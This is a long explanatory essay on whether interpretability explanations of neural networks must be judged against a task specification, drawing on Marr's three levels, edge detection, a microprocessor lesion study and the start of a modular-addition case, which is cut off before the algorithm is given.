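# Should interpretability explanations be judged against a specification of the task?

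## The claim and the standards an explanation could be held to

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for the internal parts of a trained neural network that a behaviour depends on, and try to work out what those parts do. They disagree about when such a finding amounts to an explanation. The vision scientist David Marr (1982) argued in *The Philosophy and the Approach* that studying the parts of an information-processing device is never enough to understand it, and that one also needs an account of what the device computes and why that is the right thing to compute. If he was right, and if his argument carries over from brains to artificial networks, then many published findings describe networks without explaining them.

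### Circuits and how researchers find them

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. The result of each step depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, which training changes little by little to improve a score. No programmer writes the resulting procedure. A language model, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, takes in a piece of text and returns a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Most language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. In these layers, attention heads move information between positions in the text, and blocks of artificial neurons, called MLPs, transform the information at each position. Anyone with full access to the model can read the parameters and the result of every step, but has no explanation of what these numbers mean.

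*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the field, describes the field's aim as translating a network's inner computations into algorithms that people can understand. Researchers usually study a circuit, which is a subset of the network's parts and connections that, according to its discoverers, produces a given behaviour. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) divides the work into finding the minimal set of parts responsible for a behaviour and then interpreting what that set does.

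Researchers often use ablation and activation patching to find circuits. Ablation means removing or neutralising a part of the network to see what changes. For example, a researcher might fix one attention head's output at its average value, so that it no longer responds to the input, and check whether the model can still name capital cities. Activation patching uses two inputs. The researcher runs the model on "The capital of France is" and on "The capital of Italy is", then copies the activity of one part from the Italian run into the French run. If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, that part carried information the answer depends on. Once researchers have a candidate circuit, they can ablate everything outside it and measure faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full network's behaviour on the task.

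Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that an intervention can show that changing a part of a network affects its behaviour, but the same effect may fit several accounts of what the part does. The size of the effect is also not a clean measure of the part's contribution, because other parts can partly compensate for an ablated head. They compare this with work on zebra finches, in which suddenly silencing one brain region stops the bird's song at once, but permanently destroying that region causes only a temporary deficit.

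Faithfulness has a different limit because it compares a circuit only with the network it came from. If the network gives a wrong answer, a perfectly faithful circuit gives the same wrong answer.

### Marr's cash register

Marr came to his view after being disappointed by his own work. In 1969 he published a theory that the cerebellar cortex, a part of the brain with a strikingly regular structure, is a simple and powerful memory for learning motor skills. He later concluded that even if the theory was true, nobody could learn from it how to program a mechanical arm. The celebrated recordings from single nerve cells seemed to him to have the same limitation. He decided that physiologists were describing the behaviour of cells without explaining it. Finding the proverbial cell that fires only at the sight of one's grandmother, for example, would show that such a cell exists, but not why it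 exists or how the brain could build it out of earlier cells.

His remedy was to distinguish three levels at which one has to understand an information-processing device, and his example was a supermarket cash register.

The computational level covers what the device does and why. The cash register does addition, which maps pairs of numbers to single numbers, so (3, 4) goes to 7. The "what" also includes the abstract properties of addition, which hold whether numbers are written in Arabic, Roman or binary notation. The "why" is the reason a cash register should add prices rather than, say, multiply them. Marr answered by listing what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing costs nothing, and buying nothing along with an item costs the same as buying the item alone. The total doesn't depend on the order in which goods reach the cashier, or on whether shoppers sort them into two piles and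 pay for each separately. Buying an item and then returning it for a refund leaves the customer's spending at zero. These are the rules for zero, commutativity, associativity and inverses. Marr said that, by a mathematical theorem, they define addition, which is therefore the appropriate operation.

Strictly, the four conditions do not define addition. They are also met by an addition that starts again from zero on reaching 100, as the hours on a clock start again after 12. The refund on an item priced at 30 becomes an entry of 70, but a till working this way would charge 5 for two items priced at 60 and 45. Excluding this operation requires a further condition, for instance that an extra item with a positive price always raises the total. The mistake is easy to fix, and it shows that the "why" half of the level is an argument whose premises other people can inspect and find insufficient.

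The algorithmic level, below the computational level, describes the representations and steps by which the device computes the function. A cash register might use Arabic numerals and add the rightmost digits first, carrying when a sum exceeds 9. The implementation level describes the physical parts that carry out the steps. A child adding on paper may follow the same algorithm as the register with quite different hardware, and many algorithms can compute the same function. The levels therefore constrain one another only loosely, which is why Marr doubted that anyone could understand a system by working upwards from its parts. He compared researchers who hope to explain perception from neurons alone to someone who examines feathers to find out how birds fly, but knows no aerodynamics and so can't make sense of a feather's shape.

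Philosophers still dispute how much belongs to the computational level. Shagrir and Bechtel, in *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, describe a rival reading by Frances Egan, on which the level consists only of a mathematical specification of the function. On her view, the fact that a visual filter's inputs stand for light is irrelevant to its computational theory, because the filter belongs to a class of mathematical devices that have no essential connection with vision. Shagrir and Bechtel think she describes the "what" very well but leaves out the "why", the demonstration that the function suits the task the environment sets. Shagrir (2010), in *Marr on computational-level theories*, had already argued that the "why" is explanatory in its own right. This is persuasive as a reading of Marr, since so much of his cash register passage is about shopping. But anyone who cares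 more about networks than about Marr can still adopt Egan's position, and much interpretability research is in practice closer to hers.

### The claim in three strengths

Several different demands can appeal to Marr, and they are worth keeping apart because the evidence for one may do nothing for another.

- The weak claim is that a finding about a network's parts needs a precise statement of the function it helps to explain.
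- The middle claim is that it also needs a normative account, an argument for why that function is the right one to compute in the system's circumstances. A finding without one is incomplete.
- The strong claim is that a finding without a normative account is no explanation at all.

The weak claim already rules out a fair number of explanations. "This head matters for factual knowledge" fails because it doesn't specify the inputs and outputs, whereas "This head matters for mapping the name of a European country to the name of its capital" does, and so passes. To meet the middle claim, a researcher would also have to explain why a system in this model's position should compute that mapping. The strong claim requires no further work from the researcher, but it changes what one may say about a colleague's work that stopped before that step.

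Marr can be quoted in support of the strong claim. Towards the end of *Vision* (1982), he insisted that one cannot understand stereopsis, the perception of depth from two eyes, simply by thinking about neurons. But he also allowed that some phenomena are explained at only one or two of the levels. The afterimage that follows staring at a light bulb is mainly a matter of physical mechanism. So is the fact that a mixture of three primaries can match any colour, which follows largely from our having three types of cone in the eye. He also granted that studying the wiring and interactions of cells can show how they come to behave as they do. He reserved the strong claim for cases where the question is why a system computes one thing and not another, so a critic who uses it against a circuit has to show that the circuit's discoverers were asking that question.

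### Correct by what standard?

A normative account needs a standard of correctness. For the cash register, the choice of standard hardly matters, because the shopkeeper wants addition, the manufacturer tests for addition, and an ideal register would add. For a trained network, there are three possible standards, and they can differ. The intended task is what the designers want the system to do. The training objective is the quantity that training actually rewarded. The best available solution is what an ideal system would compute given the same data and limits.

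A language model's behavior can differ widely from the specification of its task. *Using the Tools of Cognitive Science to Understand Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports a small experiment in which GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, had to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because people write the number 30 more often than 29.

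Most of the answers to the lists of 29 are errors when judged by the intended task, which is counting. The training objective complicates this judgement. Ku and colleagues take it to be chiefly next-token prediction, in which training lowers the average value of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. This objective penalises the answer 30 when a text lists 29 letters and then states the number correctly. But few texts contain such lists, so favouring common numbers adds very little to a model's average loss over all its training text.

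As for the best available solution, it depends on which limits one grants. A system that reads the list perfectly has no use for the frequency of numbers in print. A system that reads it imperfectly does, by Bayes's rule:

P(*n* | reading) ∝ P(reading | *n*) × P(*n*)

Suppose an imperfect reading fits 29 and 30 equally well, and 30 is four times as common in text. The rule then gives 30 a probability of 0.8 and 29 a probability of 0.2, so "30" is the best guess even when the list has 29 letters. That answer is a mistake under the intended task but optimal for a system that reads the list this imperfectly. A researcher who calls GPT-4's behaviour here "correct" or "incorrect" therefore tells readers very little unless they also name the standard.

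These standards all differ from the function the network actually computes, which is its input-output behaviour. One could in principle write that function out as an enormous table, in which the entry for a particular list of 29 letters might be "30". That entry would be accurate, because the table records whatever the network outputs. For the same reason, no one could use the table alone to find the network's mistakes.

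Marr's chapter illustrates the same point with Werner Reichardt and Tomaso Poggio's formula for how a housefly turns in flight, given the position and speed of a target in its visual field. The fly's built-in settings suit chasing another fly a few inches away, but the fly will also set out after an elephant a hundred yards off and never reach it. The formula describes both chases equally well, so we can call the second a failure only if we add what the tracking is for. Bechtel and Shagrir make this part of their account of the computational level in *The non-redundant contributions of Marr's three levels of analysis*. They hold that the environment determines which computations a mechanism needs to perform, and that the mechanism may fail to perform them.

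Writers on neural networks have used different standards for Marr's top level, often without noting the difference. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, define the level by the desired transformation from inputs to outputs, which sounds like the intended task. They also cite earlier work by Hamrick and Mohamed, which describes a network trained by reward at this level as maximising that reward, which is the training objective. Ku and colleagues list both the training objective and optimal benchmarks. They add that one thing people understand well about a system is the function that training optimises it to perform, because people define the objective explicitly. People do understand the formula for the score, but that formula may not capture what the designers wanted, and the network may not have ended up computing anything that anyone defined.

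The weak claim is ambiguous for the same reason. A "precise statement of the function" could mean a task specification, which gives the correct output for each input in a stated domain, or a careful description of the function the model actually computes. Either one defines what a circuit is supposed to explain, but only a task specification allows some of the model's outputs to count as mistakes.

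### Who asks for what

*An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for bringing Marr's top level into interpretability. It argues that many studies treat locating a part with a causal effect as if that explained the mechanism. In its example of factual recall, researchers had located facts in the middle MLP layers of a GPT model without explaining how the model recalls them, and later work found that intervening in those layers did not reliably edit the facts.

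Vilas and colleagues ask researchers to begin by defining the capacity as a formal problem, and they do this for factual recall. A fact is a triple (*S*, *R*, *A*) of subject, relation and attribute, such as (France, capital, Paris), and a fact domain *D* is a set of such triples. The input is an incomplete triple (*S*, *R*, ⊥), where ⊥ marks the gap, and the output is a completion of it that belongs to *D*. This is a full task specification, because it makes "Lyon" a wrong completion of (France, capital, ⊥) whatever any network produces. As Marr would want, the definition leaves open the lower levels, which are the algorithm and its implementation. Vilas and colleagues sketch one candidate algorithm, which boosts the attributes associated with the subject, with the relation and with the two together, combines the results and returns the attribute with the highest value. They suggest that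 stored pairs of patterns and associated information could carry out the boosting, and that MLP or attention layers could implement those pairs.

Vilas and colleagues also want the analysis to say why the behaviour occurs in its context. Their example is that a setting where users expect truthful information, such as a chatbot, encourages factual recall to emerge. This is much weaker than the argument about the shopping bill, because it gives only a possible cause of the capacity and relies on the intended task to do so. A model that has only learned to predict text has been trained on many popular falsehoods, and for those the likely continuation differs from the member of *D*. The example doesn't show which of the two such a model ought to produce. Vilas and colleagues don't hold the strong claim in any case, since they say a sketch with gaps can be testable and useful as long as researchers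 keep in mind its place in a fuller explanation.

Mechanistic Validity, a May 2026 website that sets out criteria for judging claims about circuits, has a stricter rule. Its *Computational Mode* lists three requirements for labelling a claim "computational". The first is a specification of the function, precise enough that a reader who had never heard of transformers could build a lookup table from it. The second is a normative account of why this function is the correct solution to a genuine subproblem of language modelling. The third is an error analysis showing that the model fails where the problem itself is ambiguous or ill-defined, rather than at arbitrary places. Evidence that ablating a part hurts performance does not count towards any of these requirements, and high faithfulness on a single set of prompts is not enough.

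A claim that lacks the normative account only drops to "algorithmic" and otherwise stands, so the rule expresses the middle claim and falls well short of the strong one. The error analysis is the most useful of the three requirements because it can show that the normative account is wrong. Taken literally, though, it is too strict. Marr's own example, a cash register, goes wrong on very large totals if its display holds only six digits, for a reason unrelated to the nature of addition. Under the rule, "this register adds" would then drop to an algorithmic claim at best.

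Ku and colleagues use the three levels more loosely, to sort the tools cognitive science can offer. They consider a computational-level analysis informative even when the algorithm and implementation are unclear, and they set no conditions on work that starts from circuits.

Opposition comes from the bottom-up programme. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) describes the approach as "studying small pieces without an a priori theory". He admits that this looks like an odd choice, but argues that people who start with a plausible hypothesis tend to find support for it whether or not it is true. For example, networks trained to classify photographs contain dog-head detectors, as one would expect, but an earlier layer already has detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, which together predict a dog's head very well. A simple classifier trained on that layer's activity will therefore detect dog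 heads, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the layer already contains a dog-head detector. Marr's followers run the same risk, because someone who starts with a proof of what the correct solution must look like has an unusually plausible hypothesis and could easily see it everywhere.

Vilas and colleagues reply that bottom-up work also makes assumptions, in its choice of parts, inputs and behaviours, and that unstated assumptions are the hardest to test. Both sides have a point, but they are partly addressing different questions. Olah's worry is about the order of discovery, whereas the weak and middle claims are about what a finished explanation contains. A researcher could find a circuit with no theory in mind and supply the specification afterwards. Olah's own term "detector" even requires a specification, because a detector can misfire, and calling something a misfire requires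 stating what the detector should respond to. He does disagree with Marr about the strong claim. He maintains that for small enough circuits, statements about behaviour become matters of mathematical reasoning that one can check outright. If so, those statements are true and informative without an account of what counts as correct behaviour.

Current definitions in the field are mostly consistent with his view. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) defines a mechanism as a set of entities and activities whose organisation produces a phenomenon. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations to be falsifiable and to trace an unbroken causal chain through the model. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) scores explanations on faithfulness and complexity.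 A circuit for a useless or mistaken behaviour could satisfy any of these, because "why" has two senses here. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) takes the typical scientific question to be why a phenomenon occurred, which a causal history can answer. Marr was asking why the function is the right one, and a causal history alone can't answer that. The strong claim amounts to saying that only an answer to Marr's question counts as an explanation, which needs an argument beyond the cash register example.

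The weak claim has much broader support. Hu and colleagues, who cite Marr, ask researchers to specify what they want to explain precisely enough to settle what kind of organisation the explanation must capture. They say nothing about whether the behaviour is correct. Even this may not be possible for the behaviours people care about most. Pillow (2024) observes that starting from the problem, as Marr proposed, has worked for easy cases such as judging the direction of a sound with two ears. Lloyd Jeffress proposed an algorithm for that task in 1948, decades before physiologists found circuits of the kind he had described. For hard cases such as recognising objects, it is difficult even to formulate the problem. "Give the user a helpful answer" is surely harder still to formulate, and researchers who insist on a specification may be limited to the small tasks they can specify.

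## Edge detection and the microprocessor: two cases from outside machine learning

Finding the edges in an image is a small enough task to specify, and the theory Marr developed for it with Ellen Hildreth illustrates what he wanted an explanation to contain. *Theory of Edge Detection* (Marr and Hildreth, 1980) starts from the purpose of early vision, which in their view is to describe the image so that later stages can work out how much light the visible surfaces reflect, what light falls on them, which way they face and how far away they are. Sharp changes in brightness serve this purpose because they usually come from a shadow or other change in the lighting, or from a change in a surface's distance, slant or reflectance. A map of these changes is therefore a fair first guide to where things in the scene begin and end.

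### Finding an edge from second differences

Suppose one row of an image has brightness values 10, 10, 10, 20, 20, 20. Subtracting each number from the next gives the first differences 0, 0, 10, 0, 0, which peak at the edge. Subtracting again gives the second differences 0, 10, −10, 0, which change sign between the third and fourth pixels, where the dark half meets the light half. In a continuous image, the second derivative replaces the second differences, and a place where it passes through zero is called a zero crossing. Marr and Hildreth reduce the detection of brightness changes to finding zero crossings.

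Real images are noisier than this. In the row 10, 11, 10, 20, 19, 20, the second differences are −2, 11, −11, 2. They change sign three times, although the row has only one edge worth reporting. Smoothing the row first fixes this. Replacing each inner point with half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's gives 10.5, 12.75, 17.25 and 19.5. The second differences are then 2.25 and −2.25, which change sign once, in the right place.

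The choice of weights matters. A flat average of each point and its two neighbours gives second differences of about −0.67 and 0.67, which is the pattern for an edge running from light to dark, the wrong way round. Marr and Hildreth derive suitable weights from two requirements. Brightness changes occur at many scales, and no single filter suits them all, so each filter should respond to a narrow band of scales. Each smoothed value should also depend only on nearby points, because the causes of brightness changes are local. The visible world consists of contours, creases, scratches and shadows, and hardly ever of ripples that spread across the whole scene. These requirements conflict, since a filter that is more selective about scale has to be wider in space, and the product of the two spreads can't fall below a fixed limit. Only the bell-shaped Gaussian curve reaches that limit:

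G(*x*) ∝ exp(−*x*² / 2σ²)

Here σ sets the scale of the smoothing. The weights ¼, ½, ¼ are a crude version of this curve.

Smoothing an image *I* with G and then taking the second derivative gives the same result as applying one filter, the second derivative of G. In two dimensions, the derivative also needs a direction, and the natural choice is straight across the edge. To avoid finding that direction, Marr and Hildreth use the Laplacian, ∇² = ∂²/∂*x*² + ∂²/∂*y*², which does not depend on direction. They prove that it locates the zero crossings accurately if the smoothed brightness varies linearly along the edge. Where the brightness varies very non-linearly, the Laplacian puts the edge a little to one side. They accept this risk because filtering an image separately for every direction takes a lot of computation. The function to compute is then the set of zeros of ∇²G ∗ *I*, where ∗ stands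 for applying the filter at every point of the image.

A zero crossing in one filter is weak evidence of anything physical, so the theory requires filters of at least two sizes. If zero crossings from neighbouring sizes agree in position and orientation, a single physical cause probably produced them. If they disagree, there are probably several causes, such as a shadow lying across a painted line. The rule can fail when a shadow falls exactly along the line, but Marr and Hildreth expect this to be rare. They also use the rule to explain why, as Harmon and Julesz reported in 1973, people see Abraham Lincoln's face behind a visible grid when the middle range of scales is removed from a blocky, low-resolution portrait of him. The remaining fine and coarse zero crossings don't coincide, so on this account the visual system treats the grid and the face as separate things.

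### What the theory adds to a list of cells

In 1962 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described simple cells in the visual cortex, which respond to bars or edges at particular orientations. This led to a view of the cortex as a population of feature detectors, which a researcher could catalogue one by one. Marr and Hildreth object that a cell that only adds and subtracts the light falling on different parts of its field can't be a bar detector. Suppose it doubles the brightness of the middle point and subtracts the brightness of the two neighbours. A dim bar with values 10, 12, 10 then produces a response of 4, while a bright edge with values 10, 40, 40 produces 30. Their more basic complaint is that neither this view nor its rival, in which the cortex breaks images down into waves, directly explains what the early analysis of an image is for.

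Their theory replaces the list with a proposal about how the cells work together. The lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay between the eye and the cortex, has on-centre cells, which respond to a light spot on a dark surround, and off-centre cells, which respond to the reverse. In this theory, one kind carries the positive values of the filtered image and the other the negative values. If an on-centre cell and a nearby off-centre cell are both active, the filtered image must pass through zero between them. A simple cell that fires only when both are active therefore detects a zero crossing, and one that draws on a row of such pairs detects a short edge at one orientation.

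Marr and Hildreth also used the theory to argue against the simpler idea that simple cells compute the second derivative themselves. Derivatives along about four orientations would be enough to compute it, but simple cells divide the range of orientations into about twelve. A catalogue of what each cell responds to would include all twelve, but would give no reason to find that number surprising.

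Knowing the system's purpose also lets us say that a cell has made a mistake. Second differences change sign where brightness changes fastest, but they can also change sign where it changes most slowly. In the row 10, 20, 23, 25, 28, 38, the first differences are 10, 3, 2, 3, 10 and the second differences are −7, −1, 1, 7, so the sign changes in the flattest part of the row. The University of Edinburgh's *Zero Crossing Detector*, a reference page on image processing, warns that zero crossings occur in places that are hard to associate with edges, and recommends treating the method as a general feature detector. A cell wired as the theory proposes could respond at such a place. Its response would be correct by the formula, and is a false alarm only because the system is supposed to find boundaries in the world. Marr was aware of this gap between the formula and the purpose. Shagrir and Bechtel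 quote his remark about zero crossings, "We have no right to call these edges", to which he added that anyone who does claim the right must say why.

### Does the "why" need the world or the mechanism?

Philosophers who agree that the "why" belongs in Marr's theory still have to say what makes it explanatory. Shagrir and Bechtel propose that the computation mirrors a structure in the environment. The light that surfaces reflect tends to change sharply at the boundaries of objects, and mathematically such a change is a zero crossing of a second derivative. According to Marr's theory, the visual system detects zero crossings of a second derivative in the image. Because the two have the same mathematical form, a system that computes this function will find boundaries. The match also explains why the system differentiates rather than, for example, factorising numbers.

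Bechtel and Shagrir apply the same idea to a brainstem network that controls eye position. The network receives signals that encode the eye's velocity and has to produce a signal that encodes its position. Because the distance the eye moves is the integral of its velocity over time, the network can move the eye to the right place by integrating its input, but not by multiplying or factorising it.

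Such a match depends on facts about the world that could have been different. To perceive depth, the visual system has to work out which points in the two eyes' images correspond. Marr and Tomaso Poggio assumed that each point has only one partner, because a point on a surface can be in only one place at a time, and that depth varies smoothly almost everywhere, because most objects have smooth surfaces. Shagrir and Bechtel point out that in a world of spiky objects, a system that relied on the smoothness assumption would no longer find the right pairs, even if its wiring were the same. Someone could therefore know all of the wiring without knowing why the system finds the right pairs.

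However, the mirroring account explains less of the edge theory than it seems to. Peaks in the first derivative mark the same places as zero crossings in the second, so they would mirror boundaries equally well. The argument for the Gaussian rests on a trade-off between scale and position, and the argument for the Laplacian rests largely on how much computation the filtering takes. Both are arguments about the best available solution. Shagrir and Bechtel don't think the "why" has to show that a computation is optimal. A rule of thumb also works by capturing some real relation in the world, and identifying that relation is enough. On their reading, the middle claim's demand for a normative account is easier to satisfy than Marr's talk of optimal solutions suggests.

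Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, hold that a mathematical model explains a phenomenon, rather than just redescribing it, only if its elements plausibly map onto elements of the mechanism. The variables must correspond to parts, activities or properties of the mechanism, and the mathematical dependencies between variables must correspond to causal relations between those parts. They also think a model explains more as it includes more of the relevant detail.

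Half of the edge theory does fairly well by Kaplan and Craver's standard. Certain cells in the retina have an excitatory centre and a wider inhibitory surround, or the reverse, and subtracting one Gaussian from another describes their responses accurately. Marr and Hildreth calculate that this difference best approximates ∇²G when the wider Gaussian is about 1.6 times the width of the narrower one. Experiments on human vision had put the ratio at 1.75 for the smaller filters. The other half of the theory was a hypothesis about how simple cells are wired, which Marr and Hildreth themselves called incomplete because it ignored the cells' sensitivity to the direction of movement. By Kaplan and Craver's standard, that half would have to await confirmation of the wiring, however good the argument for detecting edges.

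The disagreement is clearest when the mechanism turns out to be wrong. In 1976 Marr and Poggio published an algorithm for matching the two eyes' images. Marr later reported that experiments on human perception had shown the brain uses a different one. He and Poggio published a replacement in 1979 but kept the computational theory. On the mapping requirement, the 1976 model doesn't explain human depth perception, because its steps don't correspond to anything the brain does. But the argument about smooth surfaces and unique positions still explains why any system that respects those constraints will usually find the right pairs. Both verdicts seem correct, since the first is about how the brain matches the images and the second is about why matching them in this way succeeds. Shagrir and Bechtel similarly describe the top level as complementing a mechanistic explanation rather than replacing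 it.

Other philosophers think the mapping requirement is too strict. Ross, in *Dynamical Models and Explanation*, disputes both of Kaplan and Craver's claims. Chirimuuta (2014), in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*, argues that work in computational neuroscience creates difficulties for the requirement, because models there can explain while leaving out the details of the mechanism. This dispute matters less for circuits in artificial networks, since a circuit is already a claim about a network's parts. Kaplan and Craver's view that a model explains because it satisfies the requirement matters more. It implies that a well-supported circuit would explain something even if no one had shown that the behaviour was right, which contradicts the strong claim that such a circuit explains nothing. Marr's cases show that an important question remains after someone has described the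 mechanism, but they don't refute Kaplan and Craver's position.

### How well has starting from the computation worked?

Pillow (2024), in *Cross Talk opposing view*, judges Marr's approach by its results. Studying the problem of vision led Marr to algorithms based on zero crossings, on small closed contours he called blobs, and on the "2½-D sketch", a description of the visible surfaces from the viewer's position. Pillow calls all of these dead ends in computer vision, where methods that learn from large collections of images overtook them. He also lists discoveries that nobody had predicted by thinking about the problems the brain solves, such as grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves around, and hippocampal replay, in which the hippocampus repeats earlier patterns of activity.

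Locating a sound with two ears, where he grants that the approach worked, is much easier to specify than vision. If a sound comes from an angle θ to one side of straight ahead, it reaches the farther ear later by roughly

Δ*t* = *d* sin θ / *c*

where *d* is the distance between the ears and *c* is the speed of sound. With ears 20 cm apart and sound travelling at 340 metres per second, an angle of 30 degrees gives a delay of about 0.3 milliseconds. Jeffress's algorithm sends the signals from the two ears along a row of cells from opposite ends. The cell at which they arrive together indicates the delay, and therefore the direction. Here the specification takes up one line and almost suggests the algorithm.

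The poor record in vision is strong evidence against Marr's advice about where to begin. It is weaker evidence about what a finished explanation should contain, because zero crossings answer Marr and Hildreth's question reasonably well. The failure was in the larger assumption that a description built from edges in this way would lead to object recognition. A sound argument for a function doesn't show that the function is useful in the larger task, or that the brain computes it. An argument for a function can also rest on false premises. *System-level brain modeling* shares Marr's view that one must understand the brain's problem before looking for its solution, but notes that Marr and Poggio's model of depth perception assumes that all surfaces have a fixed orientation relative to the eye, which is obviously untrue in nature.

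Pillow, too, would keep normative accounts. Instead of the three levels, he prefers to distinguish descriptive models, which are meant to capture the statistical structure of data, from normative models, which are meant to achieve the best result according to some objective. The middle claim is compatible with this distinction, as long as researchers may add the normative account after studying the mechanism. Máté Lengyel defended the three levels in a companion article. According to Mueller and Palmer's *Towards a Computational Model of Reality*, he argues for a pluralistic approach that builds on Marr's original insight. A pluralist could accept Pillow's examples from the hippocampus and still want to know what grid cells are for.

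### A microprocessor under the methods of neuroscience

Nobody knows how the brain works, so it is hard to tell whether a method for studying it has succeeded. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore applied the methods of neuroscience to a device that engineers understand completely. They chose the MOS 6502, a processor used in nearly identical versions in the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and an early Atari games console. A group called Visual6502 had earlier dissolved the chip's casing, photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches) connect. A simulator built from this wiring diagram gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire.

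Jonas and Kording used the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as the chip's "behaviours". They simulated ten seconds of each, with nobody playing. In the lesion study, they forced one transistor at a time to stay switched on and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game.

| Effect of damaging one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still started | 1,565 |
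| One game failed | 186 |
| Two games failed | 200 |
| All three games failed | 1,560 |

(These published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

The transistors form simple circuits such as adders, and whether a faulty one stops a game only indirectly indicates its role. Jonas and Kording therefore know it would be a mistake to call some of the 186 "Donkey Kong transistors", as an incautious researcher might. The result probably wouldn't carry over to a fourth game. The experiment is close to ablation in a neural network, and its causal finding is correct but limited: disabling any one of those transistors prevents Donkey Kong from starting.

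Their other analyses produced results that looked much like those of brain research. Some transistors switched at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn. A neuroscientist might describe a cell that behaved this way as tuned to brightness, but none of the five transistors shown was directly related to the pixel's brightness. Activity averaged over regions of the chip had rhythms like those in brain recordings, but the chip's rhythms were by-products of its computation. Pairs of transistors were only weakly correlated, although the activity of larger groups was far from independent. A clustering method sorted part of the wiring diagram into several apparent types of transistor, although the chip physically has only one.

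Some analyses were partly right. Jonas and Kording used Granger causality, which tests whether one region's past activity helps predict another's future activity. It correctly showed that the registers, which hold the numbers the chip is working on, affect the accumulator, the register that collects results. In Pitfall, however, it missed the accumulator's obvious influence on the registers. A method that compressed the activity of all the transistors into six signals recovered the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These are real features of the chip, but knowing about them does little to explain how the chip processes information.

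### What was missing?

Jonas and Kording cite Marr's levels, but their results don't prove him right, because they judged the methods against a kind of description that belongs almost entirely to his algorithmic and implementation levels. It is the description found in a textbook on computer architecture. The processor reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and switches on the parts that carry it out. If the instruction is to add two registers, the arithmetic unit adds them and stores the result. The unit contains adders, which consist of logic gates, which consist of transistors. This description doesn't explain why a computer should add, and Jonas and Kording didn't fault their results for failing to explain it.

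The failure therefore shows that an account of the algorithm was missing, not that a normative account was missing. One of the remedies they suggest does support the weak claim, which asks only for a precise statement of the function. They write that they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip contained them. The specification of a simple one-bit adder has only four entries: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 1 + 0 = 1 and 1 + 1 = 10 in binary. Suppose a researcher could make the chip perform only these sums, and then damaged a transistor so that the carry failed. The sum 1 + 1 would come out as 0 while the other three stayed right, and the researcher would learn that the carry depends on that transistor. To find this out, the researcher needs the four entries and control over the input, but doesn't need to know why people want sums.

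A better specification might also have prevented the talk of Donkey Kong transistors. A game is a program, which makes it part of the chip's input. The chip's task is to carry out each instruction as its manual defines it, whatever the program. Anyone who starts from that specification will expect damage to affect particular operations, and games to fail according to which operations they use. A normative account would add that manufacturers wanted one chip to run many programs. This makes game-specific transistors even less likely, so the account would have been of some help as a guide to research, although the list of instructions already gives most of the reason to doubt that such transistors exist.

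The study has no comparison group, so it also can't separate these contributions. To test the middle claim, some researchers could work with a specification alone and others with a specification and the reasons for it. Jonas and Kording describe their work as a check on the naive use of standard methods, and say that running simpler, custom programs on the chip might have separated its operations. A determined bottom-up researcher would surely have tried this. So the failure is evidence against a set of methods applied to three complicated behaviours, but much weaker evidence against starting from the parts.

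One of Jonas and Kording's results also counts against the view that a complete circuit diagram is enough to explain a device. Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, discusses Yuri Lazebnik's question of whether a biologist could fix a radio. He writes that an engineer would trace the components and draw the circuit diagram, and would then understand how the radio works. Jonas and Kording had a complete diagram of the 6502 and a simulation good enough to run the games, but they insist that neither amounts to understanding the chip. A radio has few enough parts for an engineer to recognise what each group of them does. The 6502 has thousands of transistors, so someone has to find the groups and work out what each one computes. The simulator reproduces the chip's behaviour perfectly, so it would get full marks for faithfulness, but it doesn't identify the groups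 or what they compute.

Jonas and Kording could call their results a failure only because they already knew how the chip works. Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* calls the experiments "rigged" for this reason. If the same tuning curves had come from an unfamiliar animal, they could have been mistaken for a discovery about how it sees brightness. Neuroscientists have no textbook description of the brain to check such findings against. Stanford's commentary on the study, *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, says nobody knows whether a hierarchy of modules can summarise the brain. The same uncertainty applies to a trained neural network, whose parameters no engineer designed. Jonas and Kording recommend testing methods on man-made systems with known workings before trusting them on the brain. For neural networks, the nearest equivalent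 is a network trained on a task so simple that researchers can write down every correct answer.

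## Modular addition: a network whose task is fully specified

Addition modulo *p* is such a task. One adds two whole numbers between 0 and *p* − 1 and keeps the remainder after dividing by *p*, so with *p* = 5, adding 3 and 4 gives 2. A cash register that starts again from zero on reaching 100, like the faulty one in the discussion of Marr's example, does addition modulo 100. The task specification takes one line:

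*f*(*a*, *b*) = (*a* + *b*) mod *p*

Addition modulo *p* has *p*² possible inputs, each with exactly one right answer. Researchers train networks on this task because they can compare whatever they find inside the network with a complete list of correct answers.

### Adding with waves

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers to add modulo 113. That makes 12,769 possible questions, and their main network saw 30% of them in training. The network receives *a*, *b* and an equals sign, and returns a score for each of the 113 possible answers. Its prediction is the answer with the highest score. From the parameters, they worked out this algorithm:

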